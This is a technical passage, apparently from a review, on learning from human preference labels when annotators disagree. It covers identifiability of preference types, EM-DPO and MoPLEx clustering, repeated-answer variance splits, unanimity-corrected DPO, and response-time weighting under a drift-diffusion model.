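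Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier study that fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Exceptions exist for four types and five candidates, and the generic result doesn't apply because it needs six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the same votes equally well. But the blocs may still be unique, since five candidates allow 120 rankings and the model has only 19 unknowns.

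### Does a third option solve the problem?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They argue that one pairwise choice per person is not enough to identify preferences, even with infinitely many people, but that one choice among three responses is.

Their counterexample for pairs is the familiar even split between opposite preferences, but uneven splits cause the same problem. Suppose 70% of people have a utility difference of +3 between the first and second responses, and 30% have −3. If indifferent people replace everyone at −3 and an equal number of those at +3, the new population has 40% at +3 and 60% at 0. The first response is chosen 68% of the time in both populations, but 30% of people strongly object to it in the original population and nobody does in the new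 one.

A third option removes this ambiguity. Suppose the first response now competes with two alternatives that are equally good. Someone who values it t more than either alternative picks it with probability

exp(t) / (exp(t) + 2) = σ(t − log 2).

The two alternatives together act like a single alternative with an advantage of log 2, so people with opposite preferences no longer cancel out. In the example, 64% of the first population picks the first response, compared with 56% of the second.

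For small differences, we can see which information the third option adds. If a response differs from its rivals by x units of a feature that people value at β per unit, its share of the choices is approximately

- 1/2 + (average of β) · x/4 with one rival, with no x² term
- 1/3 + (average of β) · 2x/9 + (average of β²) · x²/27 with two equal rivals

The average of β² reflects how spread out preferences are. Pairwise choices never reveal it, because σ is symmetric around zero, so its even-powered terms vanish.

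For the positive half of their claim, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on the theorem of Fox and colleagues about choices among several options. Besides linear utilities and logistic noise, the theorem has these conditions:

- The features vary continuously over a region that includes zero.
- The responses a person sees don't depend on that person's preferences.
- Extreme preferences are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

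The results for pairs differ because they concern different populations and apply different standards.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chidambaram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Exactly two types | Any distribution of preferences |
| Utilities | Unrestricted, for at least five responses | Linear in the features |
| Standard | Exceptions of measure zero allowed | No exceptions allowed |
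| Are pairwise choices enough? | Yes | No |

Perfect opposites are a rare coincidence when there are exactly two types, but they are common when preferences vary continuously. In a bell-shaped distribution, for example, some people lie near every value of β and others near its opposite, so we can always replace matched opposites with indifferent people. The claim that pairwise choices are insufficient is therefore right for an unrestricted population but too strong for a population of two types.

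The results for three responses differ because Zhao and Xia assume a fixed list of responses, whereas Fox and colleagues let the analyst vary the responses' features continuously. That variation distinguishes the two populations with identical three-way rankings. If utilities are linear and we halve the difference between response 1 and the others, people choose response 1 over an alternative 59.7% of the time in the first population and 59.0% in the second. A developer who asks for the best of three can't assume that this alone identifies the types, because the features must also vary continuously, and some can't, as the Pell Grant example showed.

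### Group sizes against group preferences

When types are hard to identify, it is often because a group's size can compensate for its preferences. In the 70/30 example, a minority of strong opponents has the same effect on the labels as a larger group with no preference. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses this trade-off to argue that when subgroups conflict, aggregate pairwise data can't determine both how large they are and what they want, whatever the sample size.

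In Bayesian statistics, an analyst updates prior beliefs on data to get a posterior. If two populations give the data the same probability, updating can't change their relative odds. An analyst who first thinks the 70/30 population is twice as likely as the 40/60 one will still think so after a million labels. The posterior therefore partly reflects the analyst's prior, even though it looks like a finding from the data.

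Both of the paper's demonstrations simulate two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. In the first, the pooled model's weights shrank to nearly zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on aggregate choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the model is typically off by about 9 percentage points in aggregate and 25 within a subgroup. In the second, the ratio of within-group to aggregate error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups' diversity increased from 0 to 3 on the paper's scale.

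These numbers show that a model can fit the population well and each subgroup badly, but not that the subgroups are unidentifiable. The researchers fitted one pooled model, which can't represent two subgroups even when the labels are enough to identify them. A better test would fit a two-type model to the same labels and check whether different starting points lead to different subgroups that fit equally well. The claim that the subgroups are unidentifiable also needs the earlier qualification that most two-type mixtures are identifiable from pairs, as Zhang and colleagues prove.

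The position paper's recommendations are sounder. It asks researchers who claim to serve diverse groups to disclose the subgroups' composition, report the uncertainty about each subgroup's preferences, quantify what the data cannot identify, and test how much the results depend on the assumed mixture. The last test would show when a conclusion comes from the prior.

### Training a model for each type

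Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, a method that finds types and trains a model for each. It applies expectation–maximisation, the grouping method from Aouad and colleagues' experiment, to DPO. Each type has one model for all prompts, so the method doesn't have to match types across prompts afterwards.

1. Make K copies of the starting model and give each type a share of 1/K.
2. For each person, multiply each type's share by the probability that its model assigns to all of that person's choices. Rescale the results to add up to 1. They are the probabilities that the person belongs to each type.
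3. Set each type's new share to the average of these probabilities over people.
4. Retrain each type's model with DPO on everybody's choices, weighting each person's choices by the probability that the person belongs to that type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

On the +3/−1 query, one choice of the first response raises the probability that a person is type A from 50% to 78%. Three such choices on similar queries raise it to 98%. The method therefore works best when several labels can be linked to the same person. With one label per person, it can still fit a mixture to the choice frequencies, but it can recover the true mixture only if those frequencies identify it.

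An experiment tested this with simulated people of three personalities, who chose phrases that suited them. The second personality's preferences were the exact opposite of the first's, and each person made only one choice. The table shows how often the best model for each personality correctly predicted that personality's choices.

| Personality | Share | One pooled DPO model | EM-DPO, choices between two | EM-DPO, best of three | DPO with known types |
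|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Second, opposite of the first | 30% | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 40% | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

With pairwise choices, the first two personalities cancel out and look like a single indifferent group, so the theory predicts accuracy near 50%. A third option helped with both, but accuracy remained far below what the same base model achieved with known types. Part of the improvement may come from more data, because picking one of three responses implies two pairwise results. The features were also trait scores of −1, 0 or +1, which don't vary continuously as the theorem requires.

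The second experiment used linked labels. The researchers used real opinion polls to simulate 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 answers each. EM-DPO predicted choices more accurately than the pooled model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurately for Indonesia and Mexico. It separated chosen from rejected answers by a wider margin for all four countries. In both experiments, the researchers gave each group its best model from the set, which a developer couldn't do without knowing a user's group.

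For such users, the researchers combine the models into one. They define a type's regret as the reward it loses compared with its own best model, and train the combined model to keep the largest regret small. Regret depends only on utility differences, so comparing it across types requires a common unit but not a common zero point. In the polling experiment, the largest regret was 1.73 for the combined model and 3.18 for the pooled one. These regrets are calculated for the types that EM-DPO found, so they are only as meaningful as those types.

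### Clustering people by their rankings

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how the length of rankings affects the recovery of types. It begins with an example in which people make no mistakes. Half the population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. Rankings of any three responses would be the same if half the population ranked them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Rankings of three show that people are evenly split on A against B and on C against D, but only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B are the ones who prefer C to D.

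In their experiment, each response was a list of integers, one per type, and each type ranked responses by its own integer. They trained a small language model with expectation–maximisation and measured how often it assigned new rankings to the right type. With pairwise comparisons, the model did little better than random guessing for three and four types, even with 100,000 of them. Longer rankings raised the accuracy.

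Li and colleagues attribute the poor clustering with pairs to unidentifiability. Longer rankings may make the types easier to identify, but they also provide more evidence about which type each person belongs to. Suppose the integers are independent, the types are equally common and an analyst knows exactly what each type wants. From one comparison, the analyst could place a person correctly only 58% of the time with three types and 47% with four. Poor clustering with pairs is therefore partly inevitable, even if the mixture is known.

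The model did worse than that, at about 33% and 25%, so it also failed to learn the types. But the theorems don't show that the labels caused this failure. No two types in this experiment have opposite preferences. If an analyst knew that utilities were linear in the integers, and the integers varied finely enough, pairwise frequencies could identify the types under Gautier and Kitamura's condition. The training method may have failed to use information in the labels.

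The researchers lengthen short rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them below the ones people ranked. They checked this placement on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks responses by four criteria. Ranking models trained on each criterion scored over 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones. With this and other changes, MoPLEx matched 70.9% of UltraFeedback rankings to the right criterion, compared with 26.9% for EM-DPO.

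The extra responses can't make unidentifiable types identifiable, however. If two populations produce the same rankings of the original responses, their rankings still match after a developer adds the same kind of generated response to the bottom of every list. The researchers' proof that longer lists identify the types assumes that any response can rank first, but their procedure always ranks the originals above the generated ones. The improvement must come from something else, such as better training or patterns in the text.

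The other dataset, Persona, has 12 demographic profiles and only pairwise choices, yet MoPLEx assigned 57.1% of the choices to the right profile. If the profiles were equally common and everyone saw the same kinds of responses, one choice between two responses could identify the right profile at most one time in six. The text of the prompts or responses therefore probably contains clues to the profile that anonymous choices alone would not provide.

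A developer can also represent the population's disagreement without finding the true types. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed frequencies, without sorting annotators into groups. Each model is internally consistent, and together they preserve the disagreement. The developer can use the set to generate a range of responses that reflects how people choose, but not to measure welfare. The types in either of the two populations with identical three-way rankings could serve as the set, and only one of those populations contains people whom response 1 makes worse off.

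## Disagreement, inconsistency and several labels from one person

An analyst can use linked labels to tell whether a 60/40 split means that people disagree with each other or that each person chooses inconsistently. If people disagree, the developer has groups with opposite preferences to satisfy, but if each person is inconsistent, everyone mildly prefers the same response. Telling these cases apart is easier than working out which types exist.

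### Two sources of variance

Score a label 1 if the person chooses the first response and 0 otherwise. With a choice frequency of 0.6, the variance of the labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Now let P be a person's own probability of choosing the first response. The variance has two parts:

variance of labels = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P.

The first part of the variance comes from people being inconsistent in their own choices, and the second from differences between people. The table shows both parts for four populations with nearly the same choice frequency.

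| Population | Within-person part | Between-person part | Two answers from one person match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the first response 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0 | 52% |
| The +3/−1 population | 0.121 | 0.117 | 76% |
| The 65/35 population | 0.048 | 0.192 | 90% |
| 60% always choose the first response, 40% never do | 0 | 0.24 | 100% |

One anonymous label per person is enough to determine the total, which depends only on the choice frequency, but not how it splits into between-person and within-person parts. Two answers from each person also determine the split. Someone with probability P gives two different answers with probability 2P(1 − P), if the second answer is a fresh judgement. The share of matching pairs is therefore 1 minus twice the within-person part. Having about 50 people answer twice would usually be enough to tell the first row from the other three.

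If one person's two answers match no more often than two different people's answers, the between-person part is zero and everyone has the same choice probability. The analyst can then invert σ and, if everyone also has the same noise level, recover the average utility difference. With only anonymous labels on a single query, the analyst could not justify that step.

When people differ, two answers from each person may not show even which response is better on average. In both of the mirror-image populations described earlier, with averages of +0.35 and −0.35, 35.5% of people choose the first response twice and 35.5% choose the second twice, so two answers per person still don't distinguish the two populations. A third answer does, because 30.5% of people choose the first response three times in one population and 25.9% do in the other. It would take about 1,000 people answering three times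 each to be confident whether the average is positive or negative.

In general, m answers per person determine the averages of P, P² and so on up to Pᵐ. The average utility difference is the average of log(P/(1 − P)), which isn't a polynomial in P. So for any fixed number of answers, some pair of populations whose average utility differences have opposite signs produces the same data, though such pairs become more contrived as the number of answers grows.

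### What a forced choice hides

People may also have no preference between two responses and pick one only because the form requires it. Saravanan and colleagues include this case by supposing that a person's real answer to a query can be "first", "second" or "neither", where "neither" covers ties, refusals and responses the person can't compare. They describe each query with three quantities:

- μ is the population's overall leaning, the share of "first" answers minus the share of "second" answers.
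- τ is the lasting disagreement, the variance across people of each person's own leaning.
- α is the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it.

They score choices +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which makes every variance four times as large. The 0.24 above becomes 0.96.

In what they call the anonymous binary channel, people with no preference toss a fair coin. The first response then gets a share (1 + μ)/2 of the labels, so the labels identify μ. Theorem 3.1 shows exactly what they leave open. Any α from 0 to 1 − |μ| fits the data, combined with any τ from 0 to 1 − α − μ². For a 60/40 split, μ is 0.2, α can be anything up to 0.8, and τ can be anything up to 0.96 − α. These four populations all produce that split:

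| Population | τ | α | Two answers from one person match | Answer "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the first response 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer the first response, 40% the second | 0.96 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer the first response, 80% never have a preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone prefers the first response 20% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.8 | 52% | 80% |

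Asking people twice doesn't distinguish the first row from the last. Offering a "neither" option doesn't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. An analyst who does both can distinguish all four. Saravanan and colleagues prove in general that repeated answers identify τ, which equals the covariance between a person's two answers, and that a "neither" option identifies α. The analyst can also calculate τ from mismatches, because two people's answers differ more often than one person's two answers, and the gap between the two rates is exactly τ/2.

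The fair coin matters because a bias among people with no preference can change which response gets more labels. Suppose 30% of people prefer response A, 40% prefer response B, and the other 30% have no preference and pick whichever appears first. If A always appears first, it gets 60% of the labels, although more people prefer B. Saravanan and colleagues show that anonymous labels don't even identify μ when such a bias is unknown. A developer can restore the fair coin by randomising the order, as long as the bias depends only on position.

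The developer should respond differently to each of the three quantities. If α is high, the developer should ask more questions or let the model abstain. If α is low and τ is high, people want different things, and personalisation may help. If both are low, the disagreement is noise that the developer can average away. In a simulation with 360 queries, 512 anonymous labels per query and up to 64 observations of each richer kind, only combining repeats with a "neither" option reliably led to the right action. The anonymous rule always chose to average, so its one-in-three success rate follows from the design.

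The simulated data came from the model the theorems assume, so they don't test whether real people fit it. But they suggest that the formal guarantee is very conservative. For 95% confidence of choosing correctly on all 360 queries, the guarantee requires about 20,000 repeated pairs and 81,000 anonymous labels per query.

A high τ also doesn't prove that people have different values. If one person takes "better" to mean "more accurate" and another takes it to mean "kinder", each will answer consistently and disagree with the other. A clearer question might remove that disagreement, whereas personalising the model would preserve it.

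### Correcting DPO with linked pairs

A developer can learn about the spread of people's utilities without asking anyone the same question twice. The method that Shirali and colleagues propose needs only pairs of labels from the same person, on any two queries. It starts from an approximation. Let d be the average utility difference on a query and V the variance of utility differences across people. Then

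choice frequency ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ and measures its curvature. DPO omits the second term, as if everyone had the average preference. When d is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the choice frequency down and DPO underestimates d.

Anonymous labels aren't enough to estimate V. Proposition 5.2 proves this for M-estimators, which choose the value that minimises a sum of penalties, one for each label. With unlimited labels, that sum depends on the population only through its choice frequencies, so any two populations with the same frequencies give the same estimate. Other methods have the same limit, because no method can tell observationally equivalent populations apart.

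To estimate V, the developer trains a second model on the linked pairs. It predicts the probability that one person chooses the first response on both of two given queries. Entering the same query twice gives the average of P². Entering it once as it stands and once with the responses swapped gives the average of P(1 − P). The two add up to the choice frequency, which is the average of P, so together they determine the variance of P. Lemma 5.3 converts this into a variance of utilities:

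V ≈ (variance of P) / σ′(d)²,

where σ′ is the slope of σ.

On the +3/−1 query, the variance of P is 0.117. Using the pooled estimate of 0.45 for d, the lemma gives a V of about 2.1, compared with the true value of 4. With the estimated V, the corrected formula matches the 61% choice frequency at d = 0.83, much closer to the true average of 1. A second round gives 0.99, but a third gives 1.11, and the estimate keeps rising in further rounds. The correction ignores higher-order terms, which are large when people's utilities are as far apart as +3 and −1.

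Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in the simulation with 40 prompts, where ordinary DPO had favoured responses near the middle type's ideal. At the strength the theory recommends, the corrected policy favoured responses near the two outer types' ideals, as the best policy does. Stronger corrections brought it even closer to the best policy. The researchers could see this because they knew the best policy, but a developer with real labels would not have it as a guide to how strong the correction should be.

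Using different queries prevents people from repeating an answer from memory. But if nobody in the data labelled the same query twice, the second model must extrapolate to that case from pairs of different queries.

### Labels from every type

If the developer knows people's types, it can recover the true average exactly. Suppose the types are equally common and one member of each type labels every query. The loss in Proposition 6.1 uses only the queries on which they all agree. On the +3/−1 query, both types choose the first response with probability 0.953 × 0.269, or 25.6%, and both choose the second with probability 0.047 × 0.731, or 3.5%. The first response therefore gets 88.1% of the unanimous labels, which is σ(2). Dividing 2 by the number of types gives the true average, 1.

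The method works because odds multiply. Each type's odds of choosing the first response are exp(its utility difference). The odds of a unanimous vote for the first response, against a unanimous vote for the second, are the product of these odds, which is exp(the sum of the utility differences). With K types, the first response's share of the unanimous labels is σ(K · average utility difference). So the developer can train on unanimous labels with the DPO loss, after multiplying the reward gap by K.

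Agreement between randomly chosen labellers doesn't have the same effect. If two of them label each query, the odds that a unanimous vote favours the first response are (0.611/0.389)². Halving the log-odds gives 0.45, the same value that pooled training gives.

The +3/−1 query produces a split vote 71% of the time, and the method discards those votes. According to Theorem 6.2, when there are more than three types, a loss must ignore split votes to lead to the best policy if it depends on a query only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give its responses.

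A short argument extends the conclusion to two types. Let a and b be the types' odds of choosing the first response. The four possible votes then have probabilities proportional to ab (both choose the first), 1 (both choose the second), a and b (split votes). At the correct reward gap, the average slope of the loss must be zero:

s₁ · ab + s₂ + s₃ · a + s₄ · b = 0,

where s₁ to s₄ are the slopes for the four votes. The average utility difference depends only on ab, so the same slopes must satisfy this equation for every a and b with that product. If we raise a and lower b so that ab stays fixed, the first two terms don't change. The last two do, unless s₃ and s₄ are both zero. Split votes therefore can't influence the result.

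Discarding them increases the number of labels needed, by an amount that depends heavily on the number of types. On the +3/−1 query, the unanimity method needs only about 20% more labelled queries than inverting σ separately for each type and averaging. With ten types, five with a utility difference of +3 and five with −1, all ten agree about once in 900 queries, and on the second response about once in 20 million. Measuring the average from unanimous votes on this query would take roughly 150,000 times as many labels as averaging the types' separate estimates.

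Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest a less direct method that trains a reward model for each type, averages the rewards, uses the average to relabel the comparisons and runs DPO on the new labels. This uses every label but requires training and storing several models. If the types aren't known, a developer would first have to infer them, for example with EM-DPO.

They also tested the unanimity loss on a larger scale with Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. The prompts and responses came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the labels came from three simulated types, one preferring long texts, one medium and one short. The table shows how often each trained model ranked the two responses in a test pair in the same order as the true average utility, averaged over five training runs.

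| | Pooled labels from random types | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels did better in all five runs, though the gain for policies ranged from 1 to almost 9 percentage points. However, the comparison favours unanimous labels, because the researchers resampled the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so no training pair was discarded for disagreement. Each unanimous label therefore required at least three choices, compared with one for a pooled label.

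Unanimous labels are also less noisy, which would help even if everyone had the same preferences. If everyone had a utility difference of 1 between the two responses, a single label would favour the better response 73% of the time, and a unanimous label from three people would do so 95% of the time. Part of the improvement may therefore come from less noisy labels rather than from handling disagreement better. Giving the pooled method the same total number of choices would have separated the two effects.

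### Repeated and unstable answers

The variance split assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given that person's choice probability. This assumption fails when people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone has a utility difference of 0.45, but half of them repeat their first answer from memory. Their two answers then match 76% of the time, the same rate as for fresh answers in the +3/−1 population. An analyst who ignored memory would attribute about half the variance to lasting disagreement, even though everyone has the same utility difference.

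Waiting longer between the two questions reduces the effect of memory but gives people time to change their minds. Rewording the question also helps, but people may react to the new wording. Both changes can make people with stable preferences look inconsistent, which is the opposite of the error that memory causes.

Some people may have no stable preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had rated on a scale from 0 to 100. In the PRISM data, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful prompts are, they did so in 240 of 673. One PRISM annotator rated three ordinary chatbot greetings in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to one request for help with overriding a reactor's safety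 systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and another 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind. For example, one annotator gave ratings of 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Since the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are. Ratings of single responses may also be less stable than choices between two. Someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still consistently prefer it to a rude reply.

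The Bradley–Terry model treats a person who chooses at random as indifferent, with a utility difference of zero. That is reasonable when the choice is between two versions of "Hello", but less so when a student has never heard of the Pell Grant. The student may choose at random between an answer that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, yet would benefit greatly from the first. Asking the student twice would show that the choices are unstable, but not how much the student would benefit from the better answer.

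Discarding inconsistent people would tend to make the pooled labels stricter, because these people tend to be more permissive. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the difference in consistency, so a developer can't use them to screen people in advance and has to ask some questions more than once to find out who is inconsistent. But repeating a question in the same words won't reveal a preference that depends on the wording.

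### What datasets record

The Community Alignment dataset shows how much linked data developers can now collect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares it with the Anthropic data and PRISM.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels linked by annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
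| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each turn of a conversation, an annotator picks the best of four responses, which can reveal more about how preferences vary than a choice between two.

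An annotator with 67 comparisons provides 2,211 linked pairs, so the dataset has plenty of information for the correction to DPO, but it has much less for the variance split. The design includes many prompts that several people answered, but its listed features don't include repeated questions to the same person. Even if ten annotators made the same two-way comparison, the 95% interval for a true choice frequency of 60% would run from about 30% to 90%. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. These explanations may show whether people who disagree have different values or have understood the task differently, which repeated choices can't show.

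The dataset is also new in how it chooses the responses people see. In a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, participants varied widely in the values they preferred in a chatbot's answers. But 21 language models gave such similar answers in English that they matched only 41% of those preferences. Four responses sampled independently from a model included at least one that expressed traditional values in 15% of cases on average. The researchers instead prompted a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%.

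They then trained models on comparisons that an AI judge had labelled according to a chosen set of values. Fine-tuning on independently sampled responses hardly moved the models towards those values, but when the models were fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses, the judge preferred them to the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

The similarity of the responses also affects how much of the variance comes from differences between people. On the +3/−1 query, that share is 49%. If the utility differences were a tenth as large (+0.3 and −0.1), the same people would appear inconsistent, and the share would fall to 1%. A developer who wants to know who disagrees should therefore compare very different responses. But when utilities are linear in the features, anonymous labels reveal the average most accurately on very similar responses, so a dataset that serves both purposes needs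 both kinds of comparison.

Linking a person's labels reduces their privacy, even when a code replaces their name. Twelve evenly split yes-or-no answers have 4,096 possible combinations, more than the number of annotators in Community Alignment. Someone who knew how an acquaintance had answered a dozen such queries could in principle find that person's other choices, which might concern religion, politics or health. Prompts and explanations in a person's own words could identify them more easily.

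A developer can reduce this risk by keeping only the links that a method requires. Corrected DPO uses labels two at a time, so each pair can have its own code, unconnected to any other pair. The variance split requires even less, since the developer only needs to know, for each query, how many people chose the first response twice, the second twice, or each once. But both approaches give up the long individual records that would help a developer recover types or estimate a particular person's utilities.

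## Response times as a measure of preference strength

A developer who can't tell which labels came from the same person can still record how long each choice takes. People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times contain some information about preference strength that the choices alone don't. Echenique and colleagues prove that, under a standard model of decision-making, one timed choice per person is enough to identify average utility, even if every label is anonymous.

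Response times can help distinguish the mirror-image populations described earlier, which both split their labels evenly. In the first population, about a third of people have a utility difference of +3 and the rest have −1. In the second, about a third have −3 and the rest have +1. Suppose an indifferent person takes 20 seconds on average. Under the model, people in the first population who choose the first response then take about 14 seconds on average, and those who choose the second take about 18. In the second population, these times are reversed.

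### How evidence becomes a choice

In the drift-diffusion model, which appeared earlier as a possible source of noise in people's choices, a running total of noisy evidence starts at zero and drifts at speed v, the person's utility difference, until it reaches b (the first response) or −b (the second). The response time is how long this takes, so a stronger preference leads to a faster choice. The model gives

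probability of choosing the first response = σ(2bv)

average response time = b · tanh(bv)/v,

where tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing the first response minus the probability of choosing the second. An indifferent person takes b² on average. If we ignore the times, only the first formula is left, and with b = 1/2 it is the Bradley–Terry model. The table uses that boundary, with time scaled so that an indifferent person averages 20 seconds.

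| Utility difference | Probability of choosing the first response | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 18.5 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 12.1 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.6 seconds |
| 12 | 99.999% | 3.3 seconds |

Doubling the utility difference from 6 to 12 hardly changes the choice probability, but it halves the average time.

In the model, a person's choice on a given query is independent of how long they take to make it. Someone with a utility difference of +3 takes just as long, on average, when they choose the second response as when they choose the first. If, across a population, choices of one response are faster on average than choices of the other, people must differ in how strongly they feel.

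### Why average times aren't enough

The two formulas together give a simple way to calculate one person's utility difference:

v = b · (probability of first − probability of second) / (average response time).

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build a training method on the relation between response time and preference strength, assuming that everyone shares one reward function. Under that assumption, using response times reduces the number of labels needed, especially when preferences are strong. By their variance formulas, measuring a utility difference of 6 to a given precision takes about 34 times as many labels without response times as with them. For a difference of 1, it takes 18% more labels without them.

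The relation fails when people differ, because a ratio of averages isn't the average of the ratios. It gives 0.58 for the pooled labels of the +3/−1 population, whose true average is 1. For the 65/35 population, whose true average is −0.49, it gives +0.72, which is further off than the 0.41 from choices alone. The result always has the same sign as the majority's lead, so this method can never show that the majority favours the worse response.

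### A weight for each response time

Echenique and colleagues instead give each label a weight that depends on its own response time. Score a choice of the first response +1 and a choice of the second −1, multiply by the weight w(t), and average over all labels. Their Theorem 1 shows that the expected result is exactly the average utility difference if

w(t) = [sum of (cₖ²/t − 1) · exp(−cₖ²/2t)] / [sum of (−1)ᵏ · cₖ · exp(−cₖ²/2t)],

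where cₖ = (2k + 1)b and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For fast responses, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b. On the same time scale as before, it falls steeply:

| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 8.0 |
| 8 seconds | 3.0 |
| 16 seconds | 0.65 |
| 20 seconds | 0.31 |
| 40 seconds | 0.008 |

The proof works backwards from what the weight has to achieve.

1. Choice and time are independent for a person with utility difference v, so that person's expected score is tanh(bv) times their average weight. For this to equal v, the average weight must be v/tanh(bv).
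2. Let f₀(t) be the density of response times for an indifferent person. For someone with utility difference v, the density is f₀(t) · cosh(bv) · exp(−v²t/2).
3. The condition on the weight then becomes: the integral of w(t) · f₀(t) · exp(−v²t/2) over all times must equal v/sinh(bv).
4. The left side is the Laplace transform of w · f₀. A Laplace transform determines its function, so only one smooth weight meets the condition, and inverting the transform gives the formula above.

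Averaging the scores over people gives an unbiased estimate of the average v, because each person's score has expectation v. No score based on the choice alone can have expectation v, because its expectation is a constant plus a multiple of σ(2bv), which levels off as v grows.

In the 65/35 population, the minority's choices get an average weight of 6.0 and the majority's get 2.9, which brings the estimate down to −0.49. If the boundary is known and the model is exactly right, about 500 timed labels would be enough to show that the average is negative. On the +3/−1 query, 10,000 timed labels would give a 95% interval from about 0.92 to 1.08, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the same number of untimed labels.

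With unlimited data, timed labels would identify the whole distribution of utility differences on a query, not only the average, because the densities in step 2 differ for every strength of preference. That distribution would show how many people a response would harm. But recovering it means inverting a Laplace transform of the data, which greatly magnifies small errors.

### Finding the boundary

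The weight depends on the boundary b, which the developer doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate b from the fastest responses. Over a very short time, noise moves the total much further than drift does, so the frequency of very fast responses depends mostly on how far away the boundary is and hardly at all on people's preferences.

To isolate those responses, they calculate L(λ), the average of exp(−λt) over all labels, for a large λ. Slow responses contribute almost nothing to it. Theorem 2 proves that −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b as λ grows, provided that λ grows slowly enough with the number of labels. This estimate converges slowly. In one of their simulated populations, it would still be about 6% too low with a million labels. Theorem 3 removes most of that error by combining two values of λ:

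b ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

The main error in log L(λ) is a constant, so it cancels in the subtraction.

For linear utilities, the developer calculates each label's weighted score and regresses the scores on the differences between the responses' features. Each score is a very noisy estimate of one person's utility difference, but the errors average out, and Theorem 5 proves that the regression recovers the population's average feature weights. Unlike methods that use only choice frequencies, the regression needs neither symmetric disagreement nor very similar responses. It does require that the queries people label are unrelated to their preferences. If this condition holds and the rest of the model is right, the distortion discussed earlier falls to 1.

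### Experiments with simulated and real choices

The simulations follow the drift-diffusion model exactly and use 1,000 to 10 million labels. In each one, the error of the choice-only estimate eventually stopped falling, while the error of the timed estimate kept shrinking. The choice-only error can be small when preferences vary little. For a population with utility differences spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.75, the choice-only estimate settles at about 0.22 instead of the true average of 0.25.

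The test on real people used data from an earlier experiment in which participants chose between a smaller payment today and $10 after a delay of between one day and a year. After exclusions, the data contained 13,793 choices by 98 people. Echenique and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, averaged the fits, and tried to recover that average from anonymous samples of the choices. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. Pooled training levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, while the estimate that used response times reached about 0.998 with 5,000 labels.

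This is a small gain. The angular error fell from about 6.5° to 3.6°, and because there are only two features, the direction is a single number, the rate at which people trade money against delay. The target also comes from choices alone, which requires assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. None of the labels concerned language model output.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tested the use of response times on food choices by 42 people. They trained a model to infer a new group's preferences from a few examples without retraining. With 16 examples, adding response times raised the model's accuracy on groups unlike those in training from 63.1% to 70.5%. Their method averages choices and times over annotators of the same type before dividing one by the other. This avoids the problem with mixed populations but requires knowing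 each annotator's type.

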